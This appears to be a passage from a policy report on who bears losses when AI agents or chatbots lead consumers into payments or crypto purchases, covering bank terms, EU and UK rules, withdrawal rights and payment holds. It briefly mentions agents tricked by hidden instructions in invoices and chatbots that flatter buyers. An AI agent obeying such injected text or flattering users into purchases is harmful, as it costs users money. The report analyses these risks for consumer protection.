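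The agreement itself is more severe, judging by the passages from Section 15 quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). The bank treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". It does not monitor what agents do, even when they act on manipulated inputs, so the customer would bear the loss from RUSI's invoice. A customer who withdraws an agent's access must tell the bank and keep proof.

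Before the AI clause was added, the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had appointed as delegates, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. But human delegates have their own usernames, and the bank offers tools to limit what some of them can do. An AI agent using the customer's login has the customer's full access. Separate logins for agents, with a low payment limit and no power to add payees, would prevent many losses, while the new terms only determine who bears them.

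Citi went further in November. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that the bank's new terms treat everything an authorised agent does as the customer's own act and leave the customer responsible even if someone hacks the agent.

These terms can't override federal law. The statute behind Regulation E bars banks from making consumers sign away its protections, and Wells Fargo's liability clause applies "subject to applicable law or regulation". Suppose a hacker steals a customer's password from an agent company and uses it to make a transfer. The customer never gave the hacker the password, so the transfer is probably unauthorised and the legal limits on the customer's loss should apply regardless of the contract. If the hacker instead tricks the agent into making the transfer, the bank has a much better argument for holding the customer liable, because the customer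 did give the agent the password. A victim may struggle to find out which happened.

Card network rules, such as Visa's, bind banks and payment companies, not cardholders. Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Goodwin says Visa requires a company that lets users pay through agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction.

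A provider that follows Visa's rules will probably avoid network penalties, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions, and the records could help either side. Visa's approach puts duties on the agent's provider, whereas Wells Fargo's terms put them on the customer.

American Express offers purchase protection specifically for transactions made by AI agents. In the cases it covers, the card company bears a loss that Wells Fargo's terms would leave with the customer. Someone whose agent buys the wrong thing could therefore get a refund or nothing, depending on whether the agent used a protected card or a bank login.

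### The EU's proposed rule for shopping agents

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The law would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules on manipulative design, influencers and addictive apps. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that it also covers AI shopping agents.

Article 26, the provision on agents, reportedly sets three levels of confirmation and requires disclosure of conflicts of interest, such as a commission that an agent's provider earns from the shop the agent picked. Disclosure would give the user a reason to look for a second opinion, but the article doesn't require a waiting period in which to get one, only approval. The EU's existing 14-day right to withdraw from many online purchases is a separate protection that applies after the contract is made.

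The article also reportedly excludes financial services. If so, it would cover an agent that buys shoes but could leave out one that moves savings into an investment, where a single mistake can cost far more. This exclusion is separate from the existing derogations for financial services, which the proposal keeps, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Under current law, those derogations let member states adopt stricter national rules but don't exempt financial companies from the general ban on unfair practices.

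The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) aims, among other things, to reduce the harm that problematic digital practices do to consumers. A company that broke the new digital fairness obligations would automatically be committing an unfair practice, so consumers could use the remedies they already have. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but a fine doesn't refund the person who lost money.

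*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposed Act protects consumers well enough when AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after they entered into force.

### Should the user or the provider pay?

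Banks have a reasonable case for holding the user responsible. The customer chose the agent, gave it access and set its limits, while the bank saw only a valid login. If banks had to refund every payment a customer later disowned, dishonest customers could blame their agents for purchases they regretted. Honest customers would also have less reason to choose a careful agent or keep its limits low. RUSI reports that in October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned of "rogue agents" and urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

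But banks have a commercial reason to discourage agents as well as a security one. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that American banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. That would benefit customers but cost the banks money.

Merchants worry about disputes over purchases that an AI agent made correctly. Goodwin expects some buyers who simply regret a purchase to claim that they didn't get what was agreed. A large merchant can make the agent's provider take on this risk by contract, but a small one usually can't. The small merchant's payment processor may also penalise or drop it if too many customers dispute payments.

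Consumer groups have long wanted payment companies to bear more of the losses from fraud, and the main reasons apply at least as well to companies that provide agents. The provider decides how the agent reads an invoice, which checks it runs and when it stops to ask. It can also test the agent against thousands of fake invoices, which a small business owner can't do. It can spread losses over all its customers, so that one user doesn't lose their savings to a fault that affects everyone. Customers may also be more willing to try agents if the provider bears more of the losses. The Consumer Bankers Association itself credits the liability limits Congress set in 1978 with giving Americans the confidence to take up electronic payments.

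The provider is most clearly responsible when an agent breaks a limit or follows instructions in hidden text, because the user made no mistake they could have noticed. The provider is less clearly responsible when the agent stays within vague instructions and picks something the user dislikes. A rule could make providers refund the first kind of loss but not the second, with a small deduction, like Britain's £100 deduction, to keep users careful. The rule wouldn't help someone who runs free software on their own computer, since there may be no company to pay.

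### How liability affects the decision to add a delay

A company has more reason to delay payments if it pays for the bad ones. Suppose one payment in 2,000 is bad, the average loss is $500, and a delay would stop one bad payment in five. The delay then prevents 500 × 1/2,000 × 1/5 = $0.05 of losses per payment. If it costs the company two cents per payment in lost business and customer service, the decision depends on the company's share of the losses:

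| Company's share of losses | Saving per payment | Cost per payment | Adds the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 cents | 2 cents | Yes |
| 50% | 2.5 cents | 2 cents | Just |
| 10% | 0.5 cents | 2 cents | No |

These numbers are invented, but they show why terms like Wells Fargo's give a bank less reason to slow an agent's payments. Under the British rules, the sending and receiving banks each bear half of a reimbursed loss, so each gets only half the benefit of its own precautions. That is still much more than a bank gets when it bears none of the loss.

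Greater liability can also make banks delay too many payments. A bank that bears every loss might delay thousands of harmless payments to stop one bad one, because it counts the customers it loses but not the inconvenience to those who stay. It might also refuse AI agents altogether, which is cheaper than building a good system of delays.

Uncertainty about liability seems to have a similar effect. Albu reports that Bank of America is restricting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorises, and that it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. The bank is asking for approval rather than a delay, and it may also have acted partly out of fear of losing deposits, but this is the best available evidence that liability shapes a bank's checks on agents.

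Goodwin advises agent providers to pause and ask for confirmation when the merchant, amount or payment rail is unusual. It acknowledges that requiring users to review the terms before every purchase would reduce the provider's risk but make the product less attractive. A provider that bears few of the losses will therefore tend to favor faster purchases over more review.

The Consumer Bankers Association warns that AI agents looking for lower prices may send payments over new rails, including stablecoins, that lack the protections of cards. If a provider had to cover losses on card payments but not on stablecoin payments, it could avoid liability by steering users toward stablecoins, where mistakes are hardest to undo. To prevent this, the provider's liability would have to be the same whichever rail its agent used.

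## Rights to withdraw from a purchase, and why they rarely reach crypto

To get money back from a bank or a merchant, a customer usually has to show that something went wrong, such as a fraud or a parcel that never arrived. A right of withdrawal lets customers cancel a purchase because they changed their minds. Such a right would suit someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice, but existing rights don't cover most crypto purchases, and where they do, the buyer still has to find the seller.

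### Sales pressure, surprise and goods nobody can inspect

Lawmakers first wrote these rights with door-to-door sellers in mind. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces the American rules to a 1964 British law on hire purchase, a way of buying goods in instalments. The committee that suggested the law called the idea of cancelling a bargain "novel and not inherently attractive", but it wanted buyers to have time to understand what they had signed. Michigan passed a similar law in 1965, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a national rule in the early 1970s.

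Witnesses told the FTC that a salesman could stay until the buyer gave in. Buyers at home couldn't end the pitch by walking out, as they could in a shop. The visit was also a surprise, and sellers often disguised its purpose. One encyclopedia company's script began "I'm not a salesman so please don't be alarmed". Buyers at home couldn't compare prices either. When sales moved to the post, and later online, buyers also couldn't inspect the goods until they arrived.

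These reasons apply unevenly to a chatbot that the buyer chose to consult. There is little surprise, since the buyer started the conversation. Comparing prices takes a minute in another browser tab. The pressure is also weaker, because the buyer can close the window without offending anyone. But an AI that argues openly can be very persuasive, and one that flatters can make a buyer more confident without pushing.

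Of the reasons for a right to withdraw, the buyer's inability to inspect the purchase fits crypto best. Someone who buys a swimsuit from an unfamiliar shop learns a lot when the parcel arrives or fails to arrive. But someone who puts $5,000 into a lending platform can't see whether its borrowers will repay, and won't find out by holding the account for two weeks.

*Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) argues that these periods have lasted because government advisers found new reasons for them, not because they solved the original problems. The emphasis moved from sellers' behaviour to buyers' own biases. This newer justification fits chatbot advice better, because a person can be hasty or overconfident without a salesman present.

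### Four rules compared

| Rule | What it covers | Time to cancel | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doorstep sales | Sales from $25 at the buyer's home, or from $130 at temporary locations such as a rented hotel room | Three business days | Sales made entirely online, by post or by phone; emergencies; repairs the buyer requested |
| US home-secured loans | Many loans secured on the borrower's main home | Three business days | Loans to buy or build that home; a waiver in a genuine financial emergency |
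| EU distance contracts | Purchases from a business online, by phone or by post | 14 days | Personalised and perishable goods; travel and accommodation on set dates; prices that move with financial markets |
| EU crypto offers | New crypto-assets, except stablecoins, bought from the company offering them or a firm placing them on its behalf | 14 days | Tokens already admitted to trading; the right also ends when a time-limited offer closes |

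The FTC's doorstep rule, *16 CFR Part 429*, applies even when the buyer invited the seller, so asking for advice would not in itself remove this protection. But an FTC (2019) leaflet lists sales made entirely online among the exceptions, so the rule excludes almost everything a person buys after talking to a chatbot.

The EU's right to withdraw from distance contracts was written for online purchases and is much broader. The buyer needs no reason, and a seller who fails to mention the right can face a withdrawal period of up to 12 months and 14 days, according to Sharetribe, which makes software for online marketplaces. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal button. But buyers can lose the right to cancel digital content if they expressly agree to immediate supply and acknowledge that they will lose the right (Dreyfus, 2026, *What are the rules governing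 the three-click right of withdrawal*). An AI agent could do both without its owner noticing.

The law firm Linklaters says it is still unclear how these periods apply to agents. The date the period starts could matter a lot. For ordinary goods, the EU period generally runs from delivery, so an owner whose agent ordered the wrong shoes will see them in time to send them back. For a new crypto token, it runs from the agreement to buy. If an agent buys one on 1 March and reports it in a monthly summary on 31 March, the right will have expired before the owner learns of the purchase.

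#### The loan rule also delays the money

The American rule on home-secured loans works differently from an ordinary refund right. CFPB's *§ 1026.23 Right of rescission*, published by the US consumer finance regulator, sets out the sequence:

1. The borrower signs the loan and receives the required disclosures and a notice of the right to cancel. The period starts when the last of these has happened.
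2. For three business days, the lender may prepare the cheque but may not pay out any money, except into escrow, where a third party holds it.
3. The borrower can cancel in writing without giving a reason. The lender then loses its claim on the home, and within 20 days it must return any fees the borrower has paid.
4. If nobody cancels, the lender pays out once the period has ended and it is reasonably satisfied that nobody has done so.

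If a borrower signs on Friday 1 June and has received all the documents, the right to cancel lasts until midnight on Tuesday 5 June. It can last up to three years if the lender never delivers the notice or the main disclosures. Any co-owner who has the right can cancel on behalf of everyone.

Suppose a homeowner borrows $50,000 against their house to invest in a crypto platform that a chatbot recommended. The loan comes with a right of withdrawal and a delay before the lender pays out the money. A spouse who co-owns the house can cancel during the delay, and the platform never gets the $50,000. Someone who invests $50,000 of savings gets no such protection.

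The rule is also hard to waive. The borrower must have a genuine emergency and describe it in a signed statement, and the lender may not supply a printed waiver form. Without that ban, lenders would probably include a waiver in the routine closing paperwork.

#### The right for new crypto-assets

Article 13 of the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) lets retail buyers cancel a purchase within 14 days without a fee or a reason (*Article 13 Right of withdrawal*, on the website of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator). The German law firm FIN LAW (2023) explains that "retail" here means a person acting outside their trade or profession. The seller must refund the payment within 14 days of hearing about the withdrawal, normally by the same means the buyer used.

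Most people who buy crypto on a chatbot's advice will buy something well known, such as bitcoin or ether, from an exchange. These assets already trade, so Article 13 doesn't apply to them. It doesn't apply to stablecoins either, which many AI agents use to pay. That leaves new tokens sold directly by their promoters. These are risky enough to justify a right to withdraw, but if the offer has a time limit, a person who buys on the last day may have only hours to cancel.

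### Why a free right to cancel is a free option

Economists have a reasonable case for letting people return ordinary goods. Ben-Shahar and Posner (2011), in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law*, model this right as a trade-off between what the buyer learns after the purchase and how much value the goods lose before they are returned. Suppose a $100 jacket doesn't fit and is worth $20 to the buyer, while another customer would pay $90 for it. Returning it lets the jacket go to someone who values it $70 more. If the most anyone would pay for a used one were $10, the return would waste $10.

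Ben-Shahar and Posner conclude that the right to withdraw has a plausible economic basis, at least as a default rule, which buyer and seller can agree to change. They also note that American merchants often accept returns without a law requiring it. These points give weaker support to a compulsory right, which needs some further argument, such as that buyers don't notice when a seller has removed the default right.

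The account works badly for a traded token, because the main thing a buyer learns in 14 days is what happened to the price. Suppose someone buys a token at 100 and can cancel for free until day 14:

| Price on day 14 | Buyer's choice | Buyer's gain or loss without the right | Buyer's gain or loss with the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | Keep | +30 | +30 |
| 100 | Either | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | Cancel | −30 | 0 |

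If the only possible prices are 130 and 70, and they are equally likely, the right to cancel is worth an average of 15 to the buyer and costs the seller the same. A buyer who still wants the token at 70 can cancel, get 100 back, buy it again and keep the difference of 30. The seller has given the buyer a free put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. If the price on day 14 is S, the option pays 100 − S or zero, whichever is larger.

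Traders charge for options such as a 14-day right to return a token at its purchase price. The value of a short option is commonly approximated as 0.4 × price × volatility × √time, with volatility and time measured in years. For a token with a volatility of 60% a year, the 14-day right is worth about 0.4 × 0.6 × √(14/365), or 4.7% of the price. At a volatility of 150%, which is plausible for a small token, it is worth almost 12%. A seller would have to add this to the price or stop selling. Customers who forgot to cancel would subsidise those who watched the market, and customers could avoid forgetting by having an AI agent check the price on day 14.

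For this reason, the EU's general right excludes goods and services whose price depends on financial market movements that the seller can't control and that may happen during the withdrawal period. MiCA's exclusion of tokens already admitted to trading follows the same logic, but it leaves a small gap. If someone buys a token at 100 in an offer with no end date and it starts trading at 60 five days later, Article 13, as worded, still lets them withdraw and recover 100.

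A refund at the current market price would remove the option, but it would also make the right to withdraw pointless. A buyer who cancels when the price is 70 and receives 70 has in effect sold the token, which they could have done anyway if there was a market for it.

Delaying execution can avoid the problem. If an exchange waits 24 hours and then fills the order at the current price, a customer who cancels gains nothing from a fall in the price, because the order never fixed one. A customer who goes ahead risks paying more if the price rises during the wait. The market-price exception is therefore a good argument against refunding traded tokens at the old price, but not against making people wait before they buy.

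### How often buyers cancel

Few American buyers use their withdrawal rights. In 2010, Sovern's research assistants called 1,875 businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 answered questions. Of these, 155 gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. The businesses that answered had issued at least 162,546 such notices in total. Among those giving notice, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% reported a cancellation rate of 10% or more.

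Buyers seemed more likely to cancel when sellers told them about the right aloud. One seller avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Of sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. The difference was statistically significant, but sellers chose whether to mention the right, so those who did may have differed in other ways. The figures are sellers' own estimates, and nine in ten businesses didn't take part.

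Older studies found the same pattern. Sovern reports that in a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 American consumers, none had used the FTC's rule to cancel a purchase. Most had heard of it, but about 82% of buyers got their goods only after the three days had passed, too late to discover a defect in time to cancel. A companion survey interviewed 112 executives at direct-selling companies. Among the 100 who answered the question on cancellations, the overall rate was 0.3% of all contracts, though seven executives reported rates of 20% or more.

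Few buyers use the right to cancel. Sovern told Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that this may be because sellers offer better deals when they know buyers can back out, or because the right does no good. If the first explanation is correct, counting cancellations misses most of the benefit. Some state officials reported a sharp fall in complaints after their laws took effect. But sellers have little reason to improve their deals if they expect almost nobody to cancel, and in Michigan, which already had such a law, buyers had tried to cancel within three business days in only seven of 68 complaints about doorstep sales.

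How a cancellation right affects advice depends on who bears the cost of a cancellation. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) shows in a model that a generous cancellation right makes a seller's advice more credible, because a seller who has to take back unsuitable products gains less from recommending them. The developer of an independent chatbot doesn't have that incentive, since it neither receives the price nor pays the refund. It would have the incentive if it earned a commission and had to give it back when a buyer cancelled.

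More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question on cost said that cancellations had cost them nothing or very little, but this is partly because so few people cancelled. The result is also weak evidence about volatile tokens, where a seller could lose a large sum on each cancellation.

One reason buyers rarely use a right of withdrawal may be that the purchase stands if they do nothing. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports on research at Deakin University in Australia in which customers offered a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when the alternative was better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. This suggests that requiring buyers to reconfirm a purchase would stop more sales than leaving them to cancel it, although some of those sales would be good ones.

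### A refund from an anonymous address

To withdraw from a purchase, a buyer has to notify the seller, and if the seller refuses a refund, a court has to be able to order the seller to pay. Neither is possible if the buyer knows only a blockchain address. The address may belong to a company in another country, a private person or a thief. The EU right of withdrawal for distance contracts covers purchases from businesses, so a private seller probably owes no refund even if the buyer identifies them.

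Sellers were disappearing long before crypto. One witness at the FTC's hearings in 1971 had agreed to a magazine subscription mainly to get the salesman out of his house. When he tried to cancel, he found that the office didn't exist and the address on the contract was false. He threatened to stop his cheque, but the company threatened his credit rating, and he ended up with a long and expensive subscription. He could at least have asked his bank to stop the cheque, an option that someone who has sent USDC to a stranger doesn't have.

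Urbane (2026), in *Assessing EU Consumer Protection Risks in AI-Driven Blockchain Tokenized Finance*, argues that irreversible smart contracts can turn consumers' remedies into formalities. Suppose a smart contract takes a buyer's ether and issues a new token, but has no refund function. The buyer withdraws from the purchase on day 5, as MiCA allows. The contract can't return the ether, so the company behind the token must pay from its own funds. An established company with a bank account can do this easily. If the promoters are anonymous or have already spent the money, the buyer has a valid legal claim but no practical way to collect it.

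Urbane's criticism is strongest for sales with no identifiable company behind them. When there is an identifiable company, the problem is how the sale is designed. A program could hold the buyer's payment until the withdrawal period ends, much as an American lender has to hold back a loan, although a thief would have no reason to write the program that way.

### The UK's 24-hour wait for new crypto customers

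Since October 2023, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has made new crypto customers wait before they buy. When a new customer asks to see a "direct offer" promotion, which lets a person respond by investing straight away, the firm must wait at least 24 hours before showing it. The firm must then let the customer continue or leave, giving both choices equal prominence, according to the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules*.

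The wait comes before there is any contract or payment, which is even earlier than an execution delay. It also changes the default from buying to not buying. Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors* explains that first-time investors with a firm must reconfirm their request after the 24 hours, so someone who forgets or loses interest keeps their money. Since no price has been agreed, the customer gets no free option.

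The wait will continue under Britain's wider crypto rules, which start on 25 October 2027. The FCA's June policy statement, *Crypto Regime* (2026), removes it only for stablecoins issued in the UK, which the FCA considers less risky. Some firms wanted bitcoin and ether exempted too. Others complained that the marketing rules add too much friction to sign-up and could harm competition. The FCA replied that it had too little evidence that treating some crypto-assets differently would leave consumers better off.

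In the same statement, the FCA refused to give customers of crypto firms the cancellation rights that apply to many other financial services. Objectors cited practical difficulties and the speed at which firms confirm positions. A consumer group wanted more protection for people who hand their crypto to a firm for safekeeping, partly because some transactions can't be reversed. The FCA answered that its rules on information were sufficient.

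That answer is not very convincing for safekeeping services. A customer who cancels gets back the same coins, whatever their price, so the free-option problem doesn't arise. Sovern's results also suggest that many people overlook written information. However, the FCA requires firms to tell customers whether they can end the service and get their crypto back. The law firm Freshfields (2026) mentions strengthened notices of withdrawal rights in the new British rules, so the refusal may not cover every sale of a new token.

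There is much less evidence on whether the 24-hour wait changes anyone's mind. The FCA found that all the firms it reviewed had introduced the wait, which shows that firms can comply with it. In its June explanation for keeping the rule, it gave no figure for how many customers dropped out. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, because customers who never return may have reconsidered, forgotten, bought from a different platform or never seriously meant to buy. A fair test would compare customers who had to wait with similar customers who didn't, and follow what both groups did with their money afterwards.

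The rule applies only once per firm, so a person who opened an account last year can act on a chatbot's tip within minutes. A fraudster can get around the delay by telling a victim to open the account today and buy tomorrow. The rule also doesn't delay the transfer of purchased crypto from the exchange to an outside address, which is the step that nobody can reverse.

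## Banks and platforms that delay risky payments

Britain's 24-hour wait for new crypto customers doesn't delay their later transfers, but a payment provider can hold any that it finds suspicious. A hold might stop a payment to a fake shop that a chatbot recommended. It is much less likely to stop a payment into a genuine but bad investment, because the bank is looking for fraud.

### How a British payment hold works

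British banks normally have to deliver a domestic payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to keep a suspicious one for up to 72 hours longer. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) created the power, and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how banks should use it:

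1. The customer orders a payment. The bank has until the end of the next business day to find reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone else lies behind the order.
2. The bank may then hold the payment, but only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank. The money stays in the customer's account and can earn interest, but the customer can't spend it.
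3. By the same deadline, the bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from them. It stays silent if it comes to suspect that the customer is part of the fraud, or if telling them would be illegal.
4. The bank makes or refuses the payment as soon as it has its answer, and no later than the end of the fourth business day after the order.

For a payment ordered on a Monday, the deadlines are the end of Tuesday and the end of Friday. The bank owes the customer any interest or late fees that the hold causes, even if the payment never goes ahead. It owes nothing for an investment the customer missed.

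The FCA treats an unusual payment as a reason to enquire further, which isn't enough by itself to justify a hold. It expects suspicion to have a factual basis beyond speculation. Once the bank has that basis, it decides whether to release the money, even if the customer insists, and it may refuse the payment under its ordinary terms.

The power covers only sterling payments within the UK and excludes card payments that the merchant initiates. It can therefore cover a transfer from a British bank to a crypto exchange's British account, but not the later withdrawal of crypto from the exchange.

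The legal test may suit AI agents better than the reimbursement rules do. It requires only fraud by someone other than the payer, so it probably doesn't matter whether the fraudster deceived a person or an agent, as in RUSI's invoice example. A bank that spotted the fraud could stop the payment, provided the agent had authority to make it.

An AI agent could also mistake a held payment for a failed one and order the item again elsewhere. Firms that start bank payments on a customer's behalf warned the FCA that a merchant might make the same mistake and withhold the goods, only for the bank to release the money days later. The FCA considered making banks notify these firms about delays but did not require it.

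Three extra days may not be the best length. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2024), which reviews the British government's impact assessments, found the Treasury's case for the power satisfactory but said the Treasury could have discussed other lengths and conditions.

### Schemes compared

| Scheme | Trigger | Length | If the customer insists | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK holds | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone else | Up to the end of the fourth business day | The bank can still refuse | In force since October 2024 |
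| Singapore, new devices | Setting up digital banking on a new device | At least 12 hours | The customer has to wait | In force |
| Singapore, drained accounts | Online transfers of more than half of a balance of S$50,000 or more within 24 hours | 24 hours, or the bank rejects the transfer | The customer has to wait or ask the bank for another way to pay | In place at the main retail banks since October 2025 |
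| India, proposed delay | Most transfers between accounts from ₹10,000 | One hour | The payer can skip the wait | Left out of the November 2026 draft rules |
| US securities firms | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a client who is 65 or older, or a younger adult with an impairment | 15 business days, extendable to 55 | The firm can keep the hold; a court or regulator can end it | In force since 2018, with the longest extension added in 2022 |
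| US crypto cash machines | A daily limit, lower for new customers in some states | Until the next day | The operator can't accept more | Varies by state; $1,000 a day in California since 2024 |

These schemes differ in which payments they delay. India's proposal would have delayed nearly every sizeable transfer. Singapore's rules apply when there is a new device or a large outflow. British banks and American securities firms can delay a payment only when something about the particular customer or payment makes them suspicious.

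The American rule, set by FINRA, the body that oversees US securities firms, allows by far the longest wait because it deals with exploitation that can last for months. The rule permits holds but doesn't require them. A firm that places one must start a review at once and, within two business days, notify the client and a trusted contact the client has named, unless it suspects one of them. A hold could stop a 70-year-old from cashing in a pension account to pay a fraudster, but the rule wouldn't normally cover a 40-year-old in the same position.

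#### A wait for almost everyone

The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) proposed a one-hour wait for transfers of ₹10,000 (a little over $100) or more. The payer could cancel for any reason during the hour, so this was an execution delay in the strict sense. If the bank found the payment suspicious, it would explain why and ask the payer to reconfirm, and the payment would go through if they did.

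Payments above ₹10,000 account for about 45% of reported fraud cases in India but 98.5% of the money involved. Delaying only payments above this threshold would have kept small payments instant while covering nearly all the losses. But the proposal exempted payments to merchants, on the grounds that payment companies vet them and usually offer chargebacks. This exemption meant that a fake shop that passed the vetting would have been paid immediately.

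The Reserve Bank acknowledged that the wait would be costly to build and would conflict with the purpose of instant payments. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports that the bank left the wait out of the draft rules it published on 23 November. The draft is open for comment until 14 December. It would let customers set their own limits per payment, per recipient and per day, and switch off a payment channel at chosen hours. A "stop switch" would block any new payment the customer tries to start. Most of the rules would apply from July 2027, according to MK's *RBI draft*.

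These controls work only for people who set them before they need them, and someone who trusts their chatbot has little reason to bother.

#### Waits for new devices, new payees and large outflows

The 12-hour wait in Singapore protects mainly against account theft. A thief who sets up the victim's banking app on another phone can't immediately empty the account, and the victim has half a day to notice the alert. The Reserve Bank of India describes a first transfer to a new payee as another trigger for the wait, but Singapore's framework mainly treats adding a payee as an action to block during it. Neither version does much for a customer who has used the same phone for years and pays an account they added last week.

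Singapore's rule on drained accounts is more relevant to bad advice because it applies regardless of anyone's motives. Suppose someone with S$80,000 in the bank tries to move S$50,000 to a crypto platform that a chatbot recommended. The bank would hold or reject the transfer even if the platform were genuine, just as it would if the same person were paying for a new kitchen.

Crypto cash machines take banknotes and send crypto to an address, often within minutes. Several US states limit how much each customer can put in. Under California's limit of $1,000 a day, a fraudster who wants $15,000 has to keep the victim convinced for 15 days or send them to other operators' machines. Arizona allows $2,000 a day for new customers and $10,500 for existing ones. A limit delays only the money above it, so victims can still lose the first $1,000 or $2,000 as quickly as before. A few states also make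 operators hold a new customer's purchase before sending the crypto.

### Why most held payments are honest

A bank that delays only suspicious payments usually starts with a risk score, a number that software calculates from details such as the amount, the recipient and the customer's past behaviour. Even accurate software raises mostly false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the software catches 90% of frauds but also flags 1% of honest payments. For a million payments, the results are:

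| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 100 | 999,900 |
| Held | 90 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 10 | 989,901 |

The bank holds 9,999 honest payments and 90 fraudulent ones, or about 111 honest payments for each fraud. Fewer than 1% of the held payments are fraudulent. If each held payment needs a ten-minute phone call, the bank spends almost 19 hours on the phone for each fraud it finds.

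The general formula is:

honest payments held per fraud held = f × (1 − p) / (d × p)

Here p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, d is the share of frauds the software catches and f is the share of honest payments it flags. Catching every fraud would only reduce the ratio of false alarms to caught frauds from 111 to 100, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of honest payments would reduce it to 11.

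The same arithmetic shows how many honest payments simpler rules would delay. Delaying all payments would hold up 9,999 honest ones for each fraud. Suppose that 95% of frauds but only 5% of honest payments go to new payees. Delaying every payment to a new payee would then hold up about 526 honest payments per fraud. If the bank held only payments that went to a new payee and also had a high risk score, the number would fall to about six, but the bank would miss a few more frauds. That assumes the score is equally accurate for new payees, which is optimistic because the software probably already counts a new payee as a warning sign.

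These error rates are invented, but they help explain the British procedure. If a flagged payment has a 99% chance of being honest, the flag alone can hardly be reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank has to find out more by the end of the next business day, for example by checking whether other customers have reported the recipient. The FCA also says banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time, so every false alarm may take up staff time.

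### Measured results

Nobody has published figures on how well the British power works. In June 2026 a member of Parliament asked how often banks had used it in 2025 and how much fraud it had interrupted. In the Treasury's written answer, *Payments*, Blake (2026) replied that the department doesn't collect such data and that the FCA is the responsible regulator.

Two years after the power to delay payments took effect, the public still can't see how many held payments turned out to be legitimate, though much of the information probably exists. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told banks to record the grounds for each hold, its length, the payment's value and whether the bank made or refused the payment. It planned to gather data through its normal supervision first and consult on a permanent system later. The Treasury had promised in March 2024 that the FCA would discuss reporting with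 banks so that they used the power proportionately, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 12th March 2024* (2024).

The closest British evidence concerns the compulsory reimbursement of fraud victims, which began in the same month. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, estimates that push payment fraud over the main instant payment system was 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 40,000 to 35,000 a month.

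UK Finance reported a 19% rise in push payment losses in 2025, but its figure isn't directly comparable with the 21% fall that Frontier Economics found. UK Finance counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Some claims that banks closed in 2025 involved payments made years earlier, particularly in investment scams. Frontier Economics, however, includes only losses that victims reported within six months, and a claims company's data suggest that victims of investment scams take about 18 months on average to report them. The 21% figure therefore misses much of the fraud that bad investment advice would lead to.

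Frontier Economics excluded the law on delayed payments from the evaluation, so the fall can't be credited to holds. Banks changed many things at once, including their monitoring software, warnings and specialist teams. One firm introduced a system to hold and release higher-risk payments as part of a larger programme, and reported losses about 50% below its forecast. That is encouraging, but the forecast may have been too high, and the firm changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the holds.

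The evaluation found limited evidence of harm to ordinary payers. Banks had added friction mainly to riskier payments, such as those to crypto exchanges or abroad, and use of instant payments kept growing. However, total payments could grow even if some people missed deadlines because their bank held their money. At most firms, complaints to the ombudsman equalled 1% or 2% of fraud claims, but this is evidence of how banks treat fraud victims rather than customers whose legitimate payments they delayed.

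The evidence elsewhere is no better. India's one-hour wait never took effect. No published evaluation appears to separate the effects of Singapore's waits or the American limits on crypto cash machines from those of other measures. FINRA reviewed its rule before lengthening the holds, but relied largely on firms' accounts of their experience.

### Coached victims, split payments and other providers

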